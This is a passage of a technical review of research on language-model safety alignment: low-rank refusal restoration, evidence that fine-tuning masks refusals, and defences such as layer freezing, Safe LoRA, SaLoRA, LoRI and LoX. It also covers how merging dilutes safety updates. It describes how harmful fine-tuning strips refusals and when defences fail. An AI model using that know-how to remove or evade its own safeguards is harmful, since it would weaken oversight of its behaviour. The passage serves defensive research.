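To explain the fast recovery, Zhang, He and colleagues computed the gradient of the loss on a safe example for each weight matrix and applied singular value decomposition to it. The 20 largest components held 86 per cent of the gradient's energy in Llama-2, 92 per cent in Llama-3.1, 94 per cent in Mistral and 95 per cent in Qwen. They infer that the safety signal lies in a small subspace.

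However, a short example has a low-rank gradient whatever its subject. For a matrix W that receives the input xₜ at token t, the gradient is

G = Σₜ δₜ xₜᵀ

where δₜ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the matrix's output at that token. Each term has rank one, so the rank of G cannot exceed the number of tokens. A 40-token exchange about cooking would therefore also have a gradient of rank 40 or less, in a matrix with thousands of rows. A useful control would be a harmless exchange of the same length, but Zhang, He and colleagues report these shares only for safety examples.

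They also found that the gradient from one general example overlapped by 0.75 to 0.94 with the average gradient over all the safety examples. This may be less impressive than it looks, because any subspace overlaps completely with one that fills the whole space, and 256 examples of 16 tokens each would be enough to fill a 4,096-dimensional output space. Zhang, He and colleagues do not say how many directions they kept for the comparison.

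A direct intervention provides better evidence. They added only the leading k parts of the gradient step to the weights of fine-tuned models:

W′ = W − αη (σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + … + σₖuₖvₖᵀ)

Here each σuvᵀ is one rank-one part of the gradient, η is the learning rate and α sets the strength. They report that a low-rank change with k = 20 was enough to restore safety. The model remained unsafe when α was below about 0.8, and above 1.2 it refused so many harmless requests that its task score fell quickly.

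### One example is not a rank-one update

Training on one example limits the data, but it doesn't restrict each matrix to a rank-one change. A single step on a 40-token example can change a matrix by up to rank 40, and ten steps by up to rank 400. Xue and Mirzasoleiman, by contrast, trained their rank-one updates on 1,000 refusals.

Even the 20-part version would take 378,880 numbers for one up projection of the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, more than the 303,104 in Xue and Mirzasoleiman's entire smallest adapter. Zhang, He and colleagues also did not confine their repair to particular layers, so it provides no evidence about where refusal is located. Training a rank-one adapter in the middle layers on one example would connect the two lines of work, but neither group tried it.

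Zhang, He and colleagues also prove that the number of training steps need not grow with the size of the model. They assume that the curvature of the loss is at most ℓ in any direction and has an effective rank of at most r, and that a constant μ sets how steep the loss must be away from its minimum. With a learning rate η of at most 1/(ℓr), each step multiplies the remaining excess loss by at most 1 − μη, so the number of steps grows with rℓ/μ. In their tests, Llama-2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters all converged within ten epochs.

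The loss in this theorem is the loss on the training example, so the theorem can explain why a large model learns one refusal quickly, but not why it then refuses hundreds of other requests. To refuse those too, the model must already treat harmful requests as similar in some way.

### Evidence that reasoning training masks refusal

Li, Si and colleagues argue that reasoning models keep their safety mechanisms but stronger reasoning mechanisms suppress them. Their co-author Wang (2025) said in the talk *Finding & Reactivating Safety Mechanisms of Post-Trained LLMs* that post-training masks safety rather than erasing it.

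Their first evidence comes from adding safety reminders, example refusals or specially tuned text to the prompts of the 7-billion-parameter Qwen and 8-billion-parameter Llama models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 (R1-7B and R1-8B below). On the benchmark JailbreakBench, the unsafe rate of R1-7B fell from 45 per cent to between 23 and 34 per cent, and that of R1-8B from 33 per cent to between 17 and 27 per cent. Scores on school mathematics fell by 5 to 13 points. But any model that follows instructions might respond to a reminder in this way, whether or not it has a hidden safety mechanism. The same objection applies to *Safety Recovery in Reasoning Models Is Only a Few Early Steering Steps Away*, which describes the model's sense of right and wrong as "buried" because brief reminders early in the reasoning restore safe behaviour.

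The pruning experiment is more persuasive. Li, Si and colleagues scored each weight by multiplying its size by the strength of its input. They then set to zero the weights that scored in the top 40 per cent on reasoning problems but not in the top 30 per cent on safety data. This made both models much safer, whereas deleting a random 20 per cent of the weights had no effect.

The random control is poorly matched to the targeted deletion, which removes high-scoring weights and could cover anything from 10 to 40 per cent of the total. Deleting weights that matter for some other skill would show whether the effect is specific to reasoning. Li, Si and colleagues also chose the two percentages based on how safe the pruned model was on JailbreakBench, one of the experiment's two benchmarks. They report only unsafe rates for the pruned models, so these models may simply have become too incoherent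 to give harmful answers.

### What the adapters learn to match

SafeReAct uses the pruned model as its target. Let hᵢ(x) be the internal representation of a prompt x at layer i. The training program minimises a mixture of two losses:

L_align = Σᵢ ‖hᵢ(x_harm) − hᵢ^pruned(x_harm + reminder)‖

L_retain = Σᵢ ‖hᵢ(x_task) − hᵢ^original(x_task)‖

L_align moves the model closer to its pruned version on harmful prompts, and L_retain preserves the model's representations of reasoning problems. Training starts with all the weight on L_align and ends with the two losses weighted equally. It requires no written refusals. The adapters have rank 16 and train for 300 steps. In R1-8B, they cover layers 5, 10, 15, 20, 25 and 30. Only layers 15 and 20 are in the middle third, so SafeReAct does not test whether middle layers are best.

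Only the pruned model receives the reminder not to generate harmful or misleading content, so the adapters may partly learn to act as if every harmful prompt included it. Li, Si and colleagues did not test the pruning and the reminder separately, so we can't tell how much of the improvement comes from the supposedly hidden mechanism.

The results are strong. The table shows percentages before and after the repair. R1-14B is the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model from the same series, and OpenThinker-7B is another reasoning model.

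| Model | Unsafe, JailbreakBench | Unsafe, AdvBench | GSM8K | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-8B | 33 → 0 | 29 → 1 | 88 → 87 | 81 → 80 |
| R1-7B | 45 → 1 | 29 → 0 | 92 → 91 | 83 → 81 |
| OpenThinker-7B | 43 → 0 | 28 → 0 | 93 → 91 | 78 → 76 |
| R1-14B | 23 → 0 | 21 → 1 | 94 → 94 | 85 → 84 |

SafeChain, which used more than 50,000 training examples, left JailbreakBench unsafe rates of 7 to 27 per cent and lowered GSM8K scores by 13 to 25 points. Circuit Breaker, which pushes a model's representations of harmful prompts away from their original values, used the same layers and adapter settings as SafeReAct. It worked on R1-8B but reduced the JailbreakBench unsafe rate only from 23 to 17 per cent on R1-14B and hardly changed it on the other two models. Adapting these layers is therefore not enough without a suitable training target.

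SafeReAct also reduced a medical model's unsafe rate on JailbreakBench from 66 to 6 per cent, while the model's score on medical questions fell from 77 to 74. A finance model's unsafe rate fell from 47 to 3 per cent, but Li, Si and colleagues did not report its performance on financial tasks. They tested over-refusal with the harmless prompts in XSTest. Across four models, refusals rose by at most two points, to no more than 4 per cent, but the count relied on a list of fixed phrases, which can miss refusals worded differently.

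### What fast recovery shows

We would expect fast recovery if fine-tuning had only masked refusal, but also if it had removed refusal and left the model able to recognise harmful requests. In the second case, the model would only have to relearn to refuse them. Lee and colleagues' classifiers could separate harmful from harmless prompts in never-aligned models, so this recognition does not depend on earlier safety training.

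Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) provide more direct evidence of masking in *When Safety Routing Breaks*. They fine-tuned an aligned model on 100 harmless examples, then used its output matrix to read which words each layer favoured on harmful prompts. Refusal words still grew stronger through the middle and late layers, but compliance words did so earlier and ended up stronger. Starting the reply with a fixed refusal-style phrase halved the rate of unsafe replies without changing the weights. This supports masking after brief fine-tuning on harmless data, but long reasoning training or training on 1,000 harmful answers may do more damage.

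Guo and colleagues also measured how the log-probability of a refusal responds to changes in the weights. In the baseline model, before safety alignment, the most sensitive direction accounted for 49 per cent of the total measured sensitivity for refusals and 27 per cent for science answers. Refusals often share wording, which may explain some of the difference. Still, a concentrated safety signal can exist before alignment, so the low-rank gradients in *Safety at One Shot* are not evidence that an earlier refusal mechanism survived.

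The most useful control would be to give a never-aligned model the same repair. If it acquired refusal more slowly or less fully than a previously aligned model did, the earlier alignment must have had a lasting effect. Equal results would suggest that refusal is just easy to teach. Zhang, He and colleagues did not run this control, and all five of their main models started out aligned.

Li, Si and colleagues did not plan such a test either, but their choice of models allows a rough one. They state that the R1-distilled models were not built on aligned models, whereas OpenThinker-7B was built on the aligned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. SafeReAct reduced unsafe rates to 0 or 1 per cent in both groups. This counts against the idea that the repair depends on safety training from before the reasoning stage, but doesn't rule it out. The R1-distilled models already answered most harmful requests safely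 before the repair, and may have learned some refusals from the DeepSeek-R1 text they were trained on.

Two simpler controls, which neither group reports, would also help. Applying the repair to the intact aligned model would show how much refusal it adds when there is nothing to restore. Training a model on one example of declining a harmless topic, such as cooking, would show whether it learns any refusal rule just as quickly.

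## What later fine-tuning does to localised safety

None of the studies discussed so far trains a rank-one adapter in the middle MLP layers and then fine-tunes the same model on something else, so it is unknown whether refusals trained with Xue and Mirzasoleiman's recipe last. The closest test of a rank-one update used ROSI, which kept an aligned model safe through later training on harmless instructions. But Abu Shairah and colleagues calculated that update instead of training it, and the model could already refuse without it.

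Later training could undo a rank-one adapter in several ways. If the developer has merged it into the weights, training can alter it directly. If the developer keeps it separate and frozen, training can still change the input x, and so the product a·x that controls the update, or change the later layers that turn the adapter's output into a refusal. Evidence about these risks comes mostly from models with ordinary safety training. The most detailed is from Lee and colleagues, who fine-tuned six aligned models from four families on harmful data, measured what remained, and tried to protect or repair the refusals.

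### Harmful prompts remain distinguishable

Lee and colleagues' classifiers worked almost as well in never-aligned models as in aligned ones. Lee and colleagues also fitted a classifier to each intact aligned model and applied it unchanged after the model had lost its refusals. Across 72 combinations of model, layer and training run, it scored between 0.750 and 0.995, where 0.5 is chance, and in 67 of them it beat a classifier that used only the words. The models' activations therefore still differed between the two kinds of prompt, but this does not show that any of the safety training survived, because the activations of never-aligned models differ too.

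These scores measure only whether harmful prompts rank above harmless ones. Suppose harmful prompts score 5 to 7 in the intact model and harmless ones 1 to 3, with a threshold at 4. If fine-tuning lowers every score by 4, the ranking is still perfect, but the classifier now labels every prompt harmless. Something similar happened in the real models, where accuracy with the original threshold was at most 60 per cent in 49 of the 72 combinations. Guessing would give 50 per cent. Resetting the threshold using harmless prompts alone helped somewhat, raising average accuracy on new prompts in Llama-3.1-8B from 60 to 71 per cent.

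A rank-one safety adapter could have the same problem. If later training shifted a·x by a similar amount on all prompts, the adapter might stop responding to harmful requests or start responding to harmless ones, even if a·x still separated the two.

### The depth at which refusals return

Lee and colleagues restored refusals in a damaged model by replacing its internal state with the intact model's beyond a certain depth. They ran the two models side by side on the same text and replaced the state for the prompt and every generated token. Refusals stayed near zero when the replacement state came from a harmless prompt, so the effect depended on the state's content rather than on the act of replacing it.

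The depth was similar across repeated runs on the same model. It was about halfway through the network in four of the models, two-thirds of the way in Qwen2.5-14B (layer 31 of 48) and four-fifths in Yi-1.5-9B. Layer 31 is near the upper end of the range that Xue and Mirzasoleiman trained in a model with the same architecture (layers 17 to 32). These results are consistent with a refusal signal that builds up through the middle layers, but also with one that starts earlier.

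In all six models, the depth was also greater after fine-tuning on the largest amount of harmful data than after fine-tuning on the smallest amount that removed refusals. In Llama-3.1-8B, it moved from about layer 12 to about layer 17. The measurement therefore describes a particular damaged model and does not give a fixed location for refusal.

### How much one direction restores

Replacing the entire state changes thousands of numbers, so Lee and colleagues also tested how much of the effect a single direction could reproduce. Let d be the difference between the intact and damaged states for a prompt, and let u₁ be the direction that captures the most of these differences over all the test prompts. They compared three changes to the damaged state h:

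entire state: h + d
one direction: h + u₁(u₁·d)
everything else: h + d − u₁(u₁·d)

The table shows the percentage of 40 harmful requests that each model then refused.

| Model | Layer | Entire state | One direction | Everything else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, first run | 18 of 32 | 90 | 35 | 28 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, first run | 26 of 32 | 95 | 3 | 68 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, second run | 22 of 32 | 93 | 0 | 10 |
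| Llama-3.1-8B, second run | 26 of 32 | 95 | 0 | 7 |
| Yi-1.5-9B | 40 of 48 | 85 | 17 | 3 |
| OLMo-2-13B | 17 of 40 | 93 | 82 | 5 |
| OLMo-2-13B | 22 of 40 | 100 | 100 | 0 |

A single direction kept at most 0.39 of the full effect in Llama and Yi, but 0.89 or all of it in OLMo-2-13B. In the second Llama run, neither the single direction nor the remainder did much alone, but together they restored nearly all the refusals. The two parts must therefore interact, perhaps because the model refuses only when their combined effect exceeds some threshold.

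The states differ most along the direction u₁, but that may not be the direction that matters most for refusal. A better choice might have worked in Llama, but Lee and colleagues also tried adding the intact Llama model's refusal direction over several bands of layers and at several strengths. The best version restored refusals to only 37 per cent, compared with 92 per cent in the intact model.

These results don't predict that a rank-one adapter would fail in Llama or Yi, because Xue and Mirzasoleiman's sixteen updates can write more than one direction.

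### Freezing the located layers

If refusals depend on the layers up to a certain depth, freezing those layers during later training might protect them. For a developer who offers fine-tuning, the realistic danger is that a customer's dataset contains some harmful examples by accident. Lee and colleagues tested freezing in Llama-3.1-8B with sets of 100 training examples, most of them harmless instructions. They froze the first 18 of the 32 layers and, as a control, froze the last 18 instead. The ranges below cover three runs. Task loss measures how poorly the model predicts reference answers to new harmless instructions, so lower is better.

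| Harmful share and frozen layers | Refusal rate | Unsafe rate | Task loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 92–96% | 4–5% | 1.94 |
| 5%, none frozen | 0–10% | 78–94% | 1.44–1.53 |
| 5%, located layers frozen | 74–92% | 8–16% | 1.52–1.56 |
| 5%, other end frozen | 2–6% | 80–90% | 1.35–1.37 |
| 15%, none frozen | 0–2% | 82–98% | 1.46–1.49 |
| 15%, located layers frozen | 8–14% | 42–66% | 1.54 |
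| 15%, other end frozen | 0–2% | 68–96% | 1.35–1.36 |

When 5 per cent of the fine-tuning data was harmful, freezing the located layers kept most of the refusals, and the model still learned most of the task. The control kept almost none, so the position of the frozen layers mattered. At 15 per cent, most of the refusals disappeared even with the located layers frozen.

The number of harmful examples may matter more than their share. Five per cent of 100 examples is only five, and freezing also worked when Lee and colleagues trained the model on five harmful examples alone. A dataset of 10,000 examples with the same share would contain 500 harmful ones, far more than they tested, so a provider could not safely treat 5 per cent as a general limit.

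Freezing was less dependable in other models. When models were fine-tuned on small amounts of harmful data, freezing kept refusals near their original level in OLMo-2-7B but only partly preserved them in Tulu 3, which then refused 21 to 52 per cent of harmful requests, and Qwen2.5-14B, which refused 33 to 60 per cent. In Yi-1.5-9B, freezing the other end worked about as well, so that result is not evidence of where refusal is located.

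Even when refusals disappeared, freezing still made some replies safer. After fine-tuning on larger amounts of harmful data, the share of replies that the judge rated safe despite containing no recognisable refusal was 7 per cent without freezing and 30 per cent with it. Two-thirds of these safe replies included a legal or ethical warning.

When Lee and colleagues repeated the replacement test on the models with frozen layers, they had to replace the state at a deeper layer to bring refusals back. This layer was about ten layers above the frozen region in Llama and two to nine above it in the other five models. In the Llama model trained without freezing, restoring the state at layer 15 had been enough, even though training had also changed the upper layers. The upper-layer changes in that model were therefore not sufficient to prevent refusal. With the lower layers frozen, training made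 upper-layer changes that were sufficient.

### Why an earlier freezing test looked better

Li and colleagues had reached a more favourable conclusion about their safety layers, the narrower bands they found by comparing activations and scaling weights. Their method, Safely Partial-Parameter Fine-Tuning, freezes these layers and trains the rest. They report that it largely preserved safety after training on harmless data and on data they call potentially harmful, and that freezing other layers did not.

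Lee and colleagues tested the same bands in the same four models, but fine-tuned on directly harmful examples. Before fine-tuning, each model refused more than 92 per cent of harmful requests. After fine-tuning with the published band frozen, the models refused between 0 and 19 per cent. Freezing that band did not work clearly better in any model than freezing an equally wide band elsewhere.

The difference in training data can explain both results. According to Lee and colleagues, the earlier tests used ordinary instructions or backdoor data, which pairs a hidden trigger with unwanted behaviour. When a model trains on ordinary instructions, complying with harmful requests doesn't lower the loss. Refusals fade as a side effect of changes to the weights, and freezing the right weights can limit this. With directly harmful examples, complying does lower the loss, so training pushes every unfrozen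 weight towards compliance, and freezing the others can't stop it.

This suggests that freezing a rank-one adapter while training the rest of the model may be enough for harmless data but not for data that teach compliance. Lee and colleagues froze regions far larger than sixteen rank-one updates, and this still failed.

### Removing part of a later update

A developer who has both the original model and the fine-tuned one can subtract their weights and try to remove only the harmful part of the difference. Lee and colleagues split the change to each matrix into its rank-one parts and took out the two largest:

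W_repaired = W_tuned − σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ − σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ

Removing the two largest directions of the update restored most refusals in models that had been through a short fine-tuning of the attention matrices. Averaged over 12 runs on three models, fine-tuning cut refusals on AdvBench from 95.5 to 1 per cent, and the repair raised them to 94 per cent. On StrongREJECT, refusals recovered to 82 per cent, from an original 94. Over-refusal on XSTest was under 1 per cent after the repair. Removing two random directions did little, but this is a weak control because they contained less of the update than the two largest.

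The repair was much less reliable after ordinary changes to the fine-tuning. In Llama-3.1-8B, it restored 99 per cent of the original refusal rate in the standard case, but only 74 per cent when the fine-tuning also covered the MLP matrices. When that wider fine-tuning ran for eight epochs instead of three, the figure fell to 35 per cent. The two largest parts of the update held about 60 per cent of its energy in both runs, but the whole update was 50 per cent larger after eight epochs. The repair therefore left more of it behind, which may be why the remainder still suppressed refusals.

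The repair can also remove what the customer wanted the model to learn. On mixed data, Lee and colleagues looked for the smallest number of directions whose removal restored refusals. With those directions removed, the models kept 98 per cent of their improvement in predicting reference answers, but only 28 per cent of their improvement in ROUGE-L, which measures how closely generated answers match the reference ones. The developer also has no easy way to tell when the repair has failed. A warning based on how evenly the update was spread over its directions detected 3 of 14 failures and missed 10 that came from ordinary fine-tuning.

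A deliberate adversary who knows about the layer freezing or the weight repair can defeat either one.

### Projecting the update onto the alignment change

Safe LoRA, which Hsu, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Safe LoRA*, proposed, does not assume that the largest parts of an update are the harmful ones. It compares the update with the change that alignment made. If V is the difference between the aligned and unaligned versions of a matrix, and ΔW the later LoRA update, the method computes

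CΔW, with C = VVᵀ/‖V‖

where ‖V‖ is the square root of the sum of V's squared entries. It then measures the cosine similarity between ΔW and CΔW. If this is below a threshold, CΔW replaces the update, and otherwise the update stays as it is.

Suppose V has two rank-one parts of sizes 0.96 and 0.28, so that ‖V‖ is 1. C multiplies an update's component along the first output direction by 0.96² ≈ 0.92 and its component along the second by 0.28² ≈ 0.08. An update with components 1 and 5 becomes (0.92, 0.39). Its length falls from 5.1 to 1.0, and its cosine similarity to the original update is 0.56. The method therefore turns the update towards the directions that alignment changed most, and in this example also makes it much smaller.

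Hsu and colleagues present this formula as a fast approximation to an exact projection, V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ. If V is square and invertible, as the difference between two fully trained square matrices normally would be, the exact formula equals the identity matrix and leaves the update unchanged. Yet Hsu and colleagues report that the exact version also restored safety in Llama-2-7B-Chat, with only slightly worse scores than the approximation. This doesn't follow from the formula, so their implementation may have differed from it, or rounding may have affected the result.

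In the most practical test, Llama-2-7B-Chat was trained to summarise dialogues, with or without 100 harmful examples among 1,000 ordinary ones. A GPT-4 judge scored harm from 1 (safest) to 5. The last column counts replies to harmful requests that contained no refusal phrase.

| Training | Summary score | Harm score | No refusal phrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.0 | 1.06 | 3.0% |
| Summaries, ordinary LoRA | 49.6 | 1.27 | 9.7% |
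| Summaries, Safe LoRA | 51.0 | 1.06 | 3.9% |
| Summaries and harmful data, ordinary LoRA | 50.7 | 2.63 | 45.5% |
| Summaries and harmful data, Safe LoRA | 49.8 | 1.30 | 8.8% |

Safe LoRA removed most of the damage and kept nearly all of the new skill while replacing about 11 per cent of the layer updates. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, it had to replace about 35 per cent, and the share of replies without a refusal phrase fell from 20.6 to 10.3 per cent.

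A second test, on harmful examples alone, does not distinguish Safe LoRA from simply discarding the update. With every layer projected, Safe LoRA reduced Llama-2's harm score from 4.66 to 1.055, and the conversation score was 6.34. Discarding the update would restore the original model, which scored 1.058 and 6.31.

Lee and colleagues separated the effect of the projection from the effect of shrinking the updates. On Llama-3.1-8B, they applied a version of Safe LoRA to every adapted matrix, which reduced the updates to between 8 and 17 per cent of their original size. The model refused 88 to 96 per cent of harmful requests after one ordinary kind of harmful fine-tuning and 80 to 94 per cent after another. When they shrank the updates to the same size without changing their direction, it refused 48 to 78 and 28 to 70 per cent, respectively. Shrinking therefore explains a good part of the benefit,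 but the alignment directions add to it.

The result also depended heavily on the threshold. At 0.5, the same projection restored almost no refusals in these two cases, although Hsu and colleagues had used 0.35 successfully on Llama-2 with mixed data. A developer would have to choose the threshold again for each model and perhaps each dataset.

### Keeping later training away from safety outputs

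Other methods restrict the update while the model is learning. Li, Si and colleagues (2025), in *SaLoRA*, ran each layer on about 300 harmful prompts with safe responses and took the 32 output directions that these used most. With those directions as the columns of U, the trained matrix is

W′ = W + (I − UUᵀ)(BA − B₀A₀)

where B₀A₀ is the adapter's starting value. The factor I − UUᵀ removes everything the update would write along the protected directions. For a given input, then, W′ gives exactly the same output along them as W did.

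This does not freeze the model's response to a harmful prompt. Adapters in earlier layers can still write in all the other directions, and these changes alter the input to later layers through the residual stream.

Li, Si and colleagues trained four models on Alpaca and measured unsafe rates on AdvBench. The table shows their results for rank-16 adapters.

| Model | Before | Ordinary LoRA | Safe LoRA | SaLoRA |
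|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-chat | 0.0% | 23.7% | 15.7% | 3.5% |
| Llama-2-13B-chat | 0.0% | 15.7% | 10.1% | 2.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.4% | 11.7% | 8.5% | 2.9% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 47.8% | 82.5% | 63.0% | 31.7% |

SaLoRA preserved much more safety than Safe LoRA, but the comparison favours SaLoRA because its protected directions came from 70 per cent of AdvBench and the test used the other 30 per cent, whereas Safe LoRA uses no prompts. Safe LoRA also did much worse here than in Hsu and colleagues' own Alpaca test, where it cut the share of replies without a refusal phrase from 86.7 to 6.7 per cent. The two groups used different measures and training settings. Li, Si and colleagues also describe Safe LoRA as sensitive to its settings, which agrees with Lee and colleagues' threshold results.

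Mistral became safer after fine-tuning than it had been before, which preservation alone cannot explain. Li, Si and colleagues suggest that training weakened other features and left the safety features relatively stronger.

The model could still learn ordinary tasks under the restriction. On eight commonsense tests, Llama-2-7B-chat averaged 62.9 per cent with SaLoRA and 59.2 with ordinary LoRA at rank 16. Its unsafe rate was 0 with SaLoRA and 7.8 per cent with ordinary LoRA. But its task performance with SaLoRA depended on calculating the adapter's starting point from the task data. With the usual starting point, SaLoRA learned the task less well than ordinary LoRA, probably because the restriction makes training harder.

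All this fine-tuning used harmless data. SaLoRA blocks accidental changes to certain outputs, just as layer freezing blocks accidental changes to certain weights. Lee and colleagues' results give reason to doubt that such protection would hold if the training data rewarded compliance. Li, Si and colleagues' main experiments do not test whether it would.

Their explanation of the original damage is also uncertain. A classifier trained on the intact Llama-2 model lost more than 10 points of accuracy in every layer after ordinary LoRA training, and they conclude that fine-tuning had changed the safety features so much that the refusal mechanism no longer responded. But a fixed classifier can also lose accuracy because its scores shift overall, even when harmful and harmless inputs remain distinguishable, as happened in Lee and colleagues' models.

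### Training safety first and the task second

Zhang, You and colleagues (2025) come closest to the missing experiment in *LoRI*, because they train a safety adapter and then continue training it on another task. LoRI, which they designed mainly for merging adapters, freezes each adapter's matrix A at its random starting values and trains only B. In the sparse version, each task can change only a tenth of B's entries. To select them, the researchers first train all of B and keep the entries that grew largest.

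The first stage trained rank-32 adapters on general instructions mixed with 2,000 safety examples. The sparse version refused 93.8 per cent of harmful requests with Llama-3-8B and 95.9 per cent with Mistral-7B, compared with 91.6 and 91.9 per cent for ordinary LoRA. These adapters learned to refuse without learning their input directions, which are the rows of A. Thirty-two random directions per matrix evidently capture enough information about harm. A rank-one adapter has only one input direction per matrix, so the choice of direction probably matters much more.

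In the second stage, training continued on the new task, using the entries selected for it. Zhang, You and colleagues report that models trained with ordinary LoRA lost much of their safety training, while those trained with LoRI kept far more of it and still performed well on the new tasks.

The two sets of entries still overlap, by about 1 per cent on average, and Zhang, You and colleagues did not force this lower. If that is a share of all the entries, it is the overlap expected by chance, since two independent selections of one-tenth of the entries would share 0.1 × 0.1 = 1 per cent of them. The new task could then change about a tenth of the entries that safety training had used. The other nine-tenths stay fixed, which is probably why more of the safety survives.

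This is evidence that a small safety adapter can survive ordinary training if later updates mostly avoid its parameters. However, Zhang, You and colleagues used rank-32 adapters and did not confine them to the middle MLP layers.

### Strengthening safety before release

Freezing, SaLoRA and LoRI all require control over the later training. Someone who publishes a model's weights has no such control, so Perin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *LoX*, strengthen the alignment change beforehand. They subtract the unaligned weights from the aligned ones to get ΔW, keep its k largest output directions as the columns of U, and compute

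W_LoX = W_aligned + α UUᵀΔW

Their usual α of 1.25 makes the leading parts of the alignment change 2.25 times as large. They set k to the smallest number of directions that, when added to the unaligned model, bring its unsafe rate to within one percentage point of the aligned model's. In Llama-2-7B, which they had aligned on 65,600 preference examples, k was 6, so six directions per matrix were enough to reproduce the measured safety. These matrices were spread throughout the network, not just in the middle layers.

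The table shows unsafe rates on 100 harmful requests after later fine-tuning, first without LoX and then with it. Every model started at 0. "Identity shifting" is a small dataset meant to change the model's persona.

| Model and alignment examples | School mathematics | Alpaca | Identity shifting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, 65,600 | 11 → 0% | 32 → 9% | 84.3 → 42.3% |
| Llama-2-7B, 22,500 | 47 → 13% | 69 → 56% | 69.3 → 81.3% |
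| Mistral-7B, 65,600 | 22 → 10% | 69 → 66% | 36.6 → 3.3% |
| Mistral-7B, 22,500 | 12 → 10% | 80 → 77% | 48.3 → 16.0% |

LoX worked best on the first Llama model, where it reduced the unsafe rate after training on Dolly's ordinary instructions from 52 to 7 per cent, and after training on harmful examples from 63 to 9 per cent. But it hardly helped Mistral after training on Alpaca, and it made identity shifting more harmful in the less thoroughly aligned Llama. LoX had little effect on later learning. Mathematics accuracy after fine-tuning fell by at most 1.2 points in any of the four models, and the first Llama's helpfulness score after training on Dolly rose from 2.07 to 2.23.

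Perin and colleagues explain the method by claiming that fine-tuning erodes a safety subspace. As evidence, they divide the size of the total weight change inside the subspace by its overall size, and show that this ratio falls after fine-tuning. But the ratio could fall without any erosion. Suppose alignment changes the weights by 3 inside the subspace and 4 outside it, so the total length is 5 and the ratio is 0.6. If later training adds 12 in a new direction outside the subspace, the total becomes 13 and the ratio drops to 3/13, about 0.23, although the part inside is still 3.

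Their other explanation is more convincing. They varied the weights around the model and measured the unsafe rate at each point. The aligned model was close to a boundary beyond which responses became unsafe, and LoX moved it into a wider safe region. The same later update would then be less likely to push it across that boundary. ROSI's results fit this explanation too, since it preserved far more safety when Abu Shairah and colleagues applied it before fine-tuning than after.

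In longer runs on Dolly, the most helpful model with LoX still had an unsafe rate of 33 per cent, compared with 60 per cent for the most helpful one without it. Raising α further made some models produce nonsense, and for Mistral with more alignment data the highest usable value was 0.5. A developer could apply the same idea to a rank-one adapter by increasing its scale before release, but this might also increase over-refusal.

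Six directions were enough to reproduce the aligned model's safety, but against identity shifting, Perin and colleagues got their lowest unsafe rate, 7.3 per cent, by strengthening 100. Making safe responses last through later fine-tuning may therefore take a higher rank than producing them.

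## What merging does to safety updates

Merging can weaken a safety update without any further training. A developer who has one model for mathematics and another for programming can combine their weights arithmetically instead of training a new model on both tasks. If a safety adapter is included in the merge, its effect afterwards depends on how the weights are combined.

No published test appears to have merged Xue and Mirzasoleiman's rank-one middle-MLP adapter with anything else. The formulas show what could go wrong if it were merged, but the experimental evidence comes from larger updates.

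### Adding and averaging

Let W₀ be the weights from which all the models started, Δ_s the safety update, and Δ₁, Δ₂ and Δ₃ three task updates. Adding the safety update to the first task model gives

W₀ + Δ₁ + γΔ_s

where γ sets the strength. At γ = 1, both updates keep their full strength. Averaging the safety-trained model with all three task models gives

W₀ + (Δ_s + Δ₁ + Δ₂ + Δ₃)/4

The shared weights are unchanged, but only a quarter of each update remains. A rank-one safety update trained with α = 16 now acts as if α were 4.

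The number of refusals need not fall in proportion to the update's strength. Suppose the full safety update gives a harmful request a push of 8 towards refusal, and the model refuses when the push exceeds 3. At half strength the push is 4 and the model still refuses, but at a quarter it is only 2 and the model complies. Sixteen rank-one updates in successive layers could lose more than this, because later updates partly depend on what earlier ones added. If each is scaled to a quarter, an effect that passes through two of them falls to a sixteenth. A developer can avoid this loss by averaging only the task updates and then adding the safety update at full strength.

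It also matters whether the refusals come from an update or from the shared weights. If all four models came from the same aligned model, its safety training is part of W₀, and averaging doesn't dilute it. If one of them came from the unaligned pretrained model, the average lacks a quarter of the alignment change. *Model Merging and Safety Alignment: One Bad Model Spoils the Bunch* (Hammoud and colleagues, 2024) was an early warning about this kind of merge. According to *Asymmetric Collapse in Model Merging* (Choudhary, Fonseca and colleagues, 2026), it showed that merging a misaligned model with aligned ones can compromise safety.

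### Averaging factors instead of products

Software stores a LoRA adapter as two factors, B and A, so it can average the factors of two adapters separately and then multiply them:

(B₁ + B₂)(A₁ + A₂)/4 = (B₁A₁ + B₂A₂ + B₁A₂ + B₂A₁)/4

Averaging the products would give (B₁A₁ + B₂A₂)/2. Averaging the factors instead scales each trained product by 1/4 rather than 1/2, and adds two cross terms, B₁A₂ and B₂A₁, that neither adapter was trained with.

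The cross terms are especially harmful when both adapters have rank one. Let the safety adapter read a_s and write b_s, and let a mathematics adapter read a_t and write b_t. The merged update adds

(b_s + b_t)(a_s·x + a_t·x)/4

Suppose a harmful request gives a_s·x = 4 and a_t·x = 0, while a mathematics problem gives a_s·x = 0 and a_t·x = 4. The merged update adds b_s + b_t in both cases, so it pushes equally towards refusal. Averaging the products would instead add 2b_s for the harmful request and 2b_t for the mathematics problem.

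The result also depends on arbitrary signs. Reversing the signs of both factors leaves an adapter's product unchanged, because (−B)(−A) = BA. But averaging an adapter's factors with those of its sign-reversed copy gives zero, even though the two are equivalent.

### How a task update disturbs a rank-one update

Safety and task updates can interfere even when both keep their full strength. If they change the same matrix, they add b_s(a_s·x) + b_t(a_t·x) to its output, where x is the input and s and t denote the safety and task updates. Suppose b_s has length 1 and a harmful request gives a_s·x = 5. If the task update adds −2 along b_s on the same request, the total along b_s falls to 3. A task update that adds +2 along b_s on harmless prompts may cause the model to refuse them.

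A single input can activate both updates even when their input directions are orthogonal. For example, if the safety direction is a_s = (1, 0) and the task direction is a_t = (0, 1), the input x = (3, 4) gives a_s·x = 3 and a_t·x = 4. The task update avoids interfering with the safety update only if a_t·x is close to zero for harmful requests.

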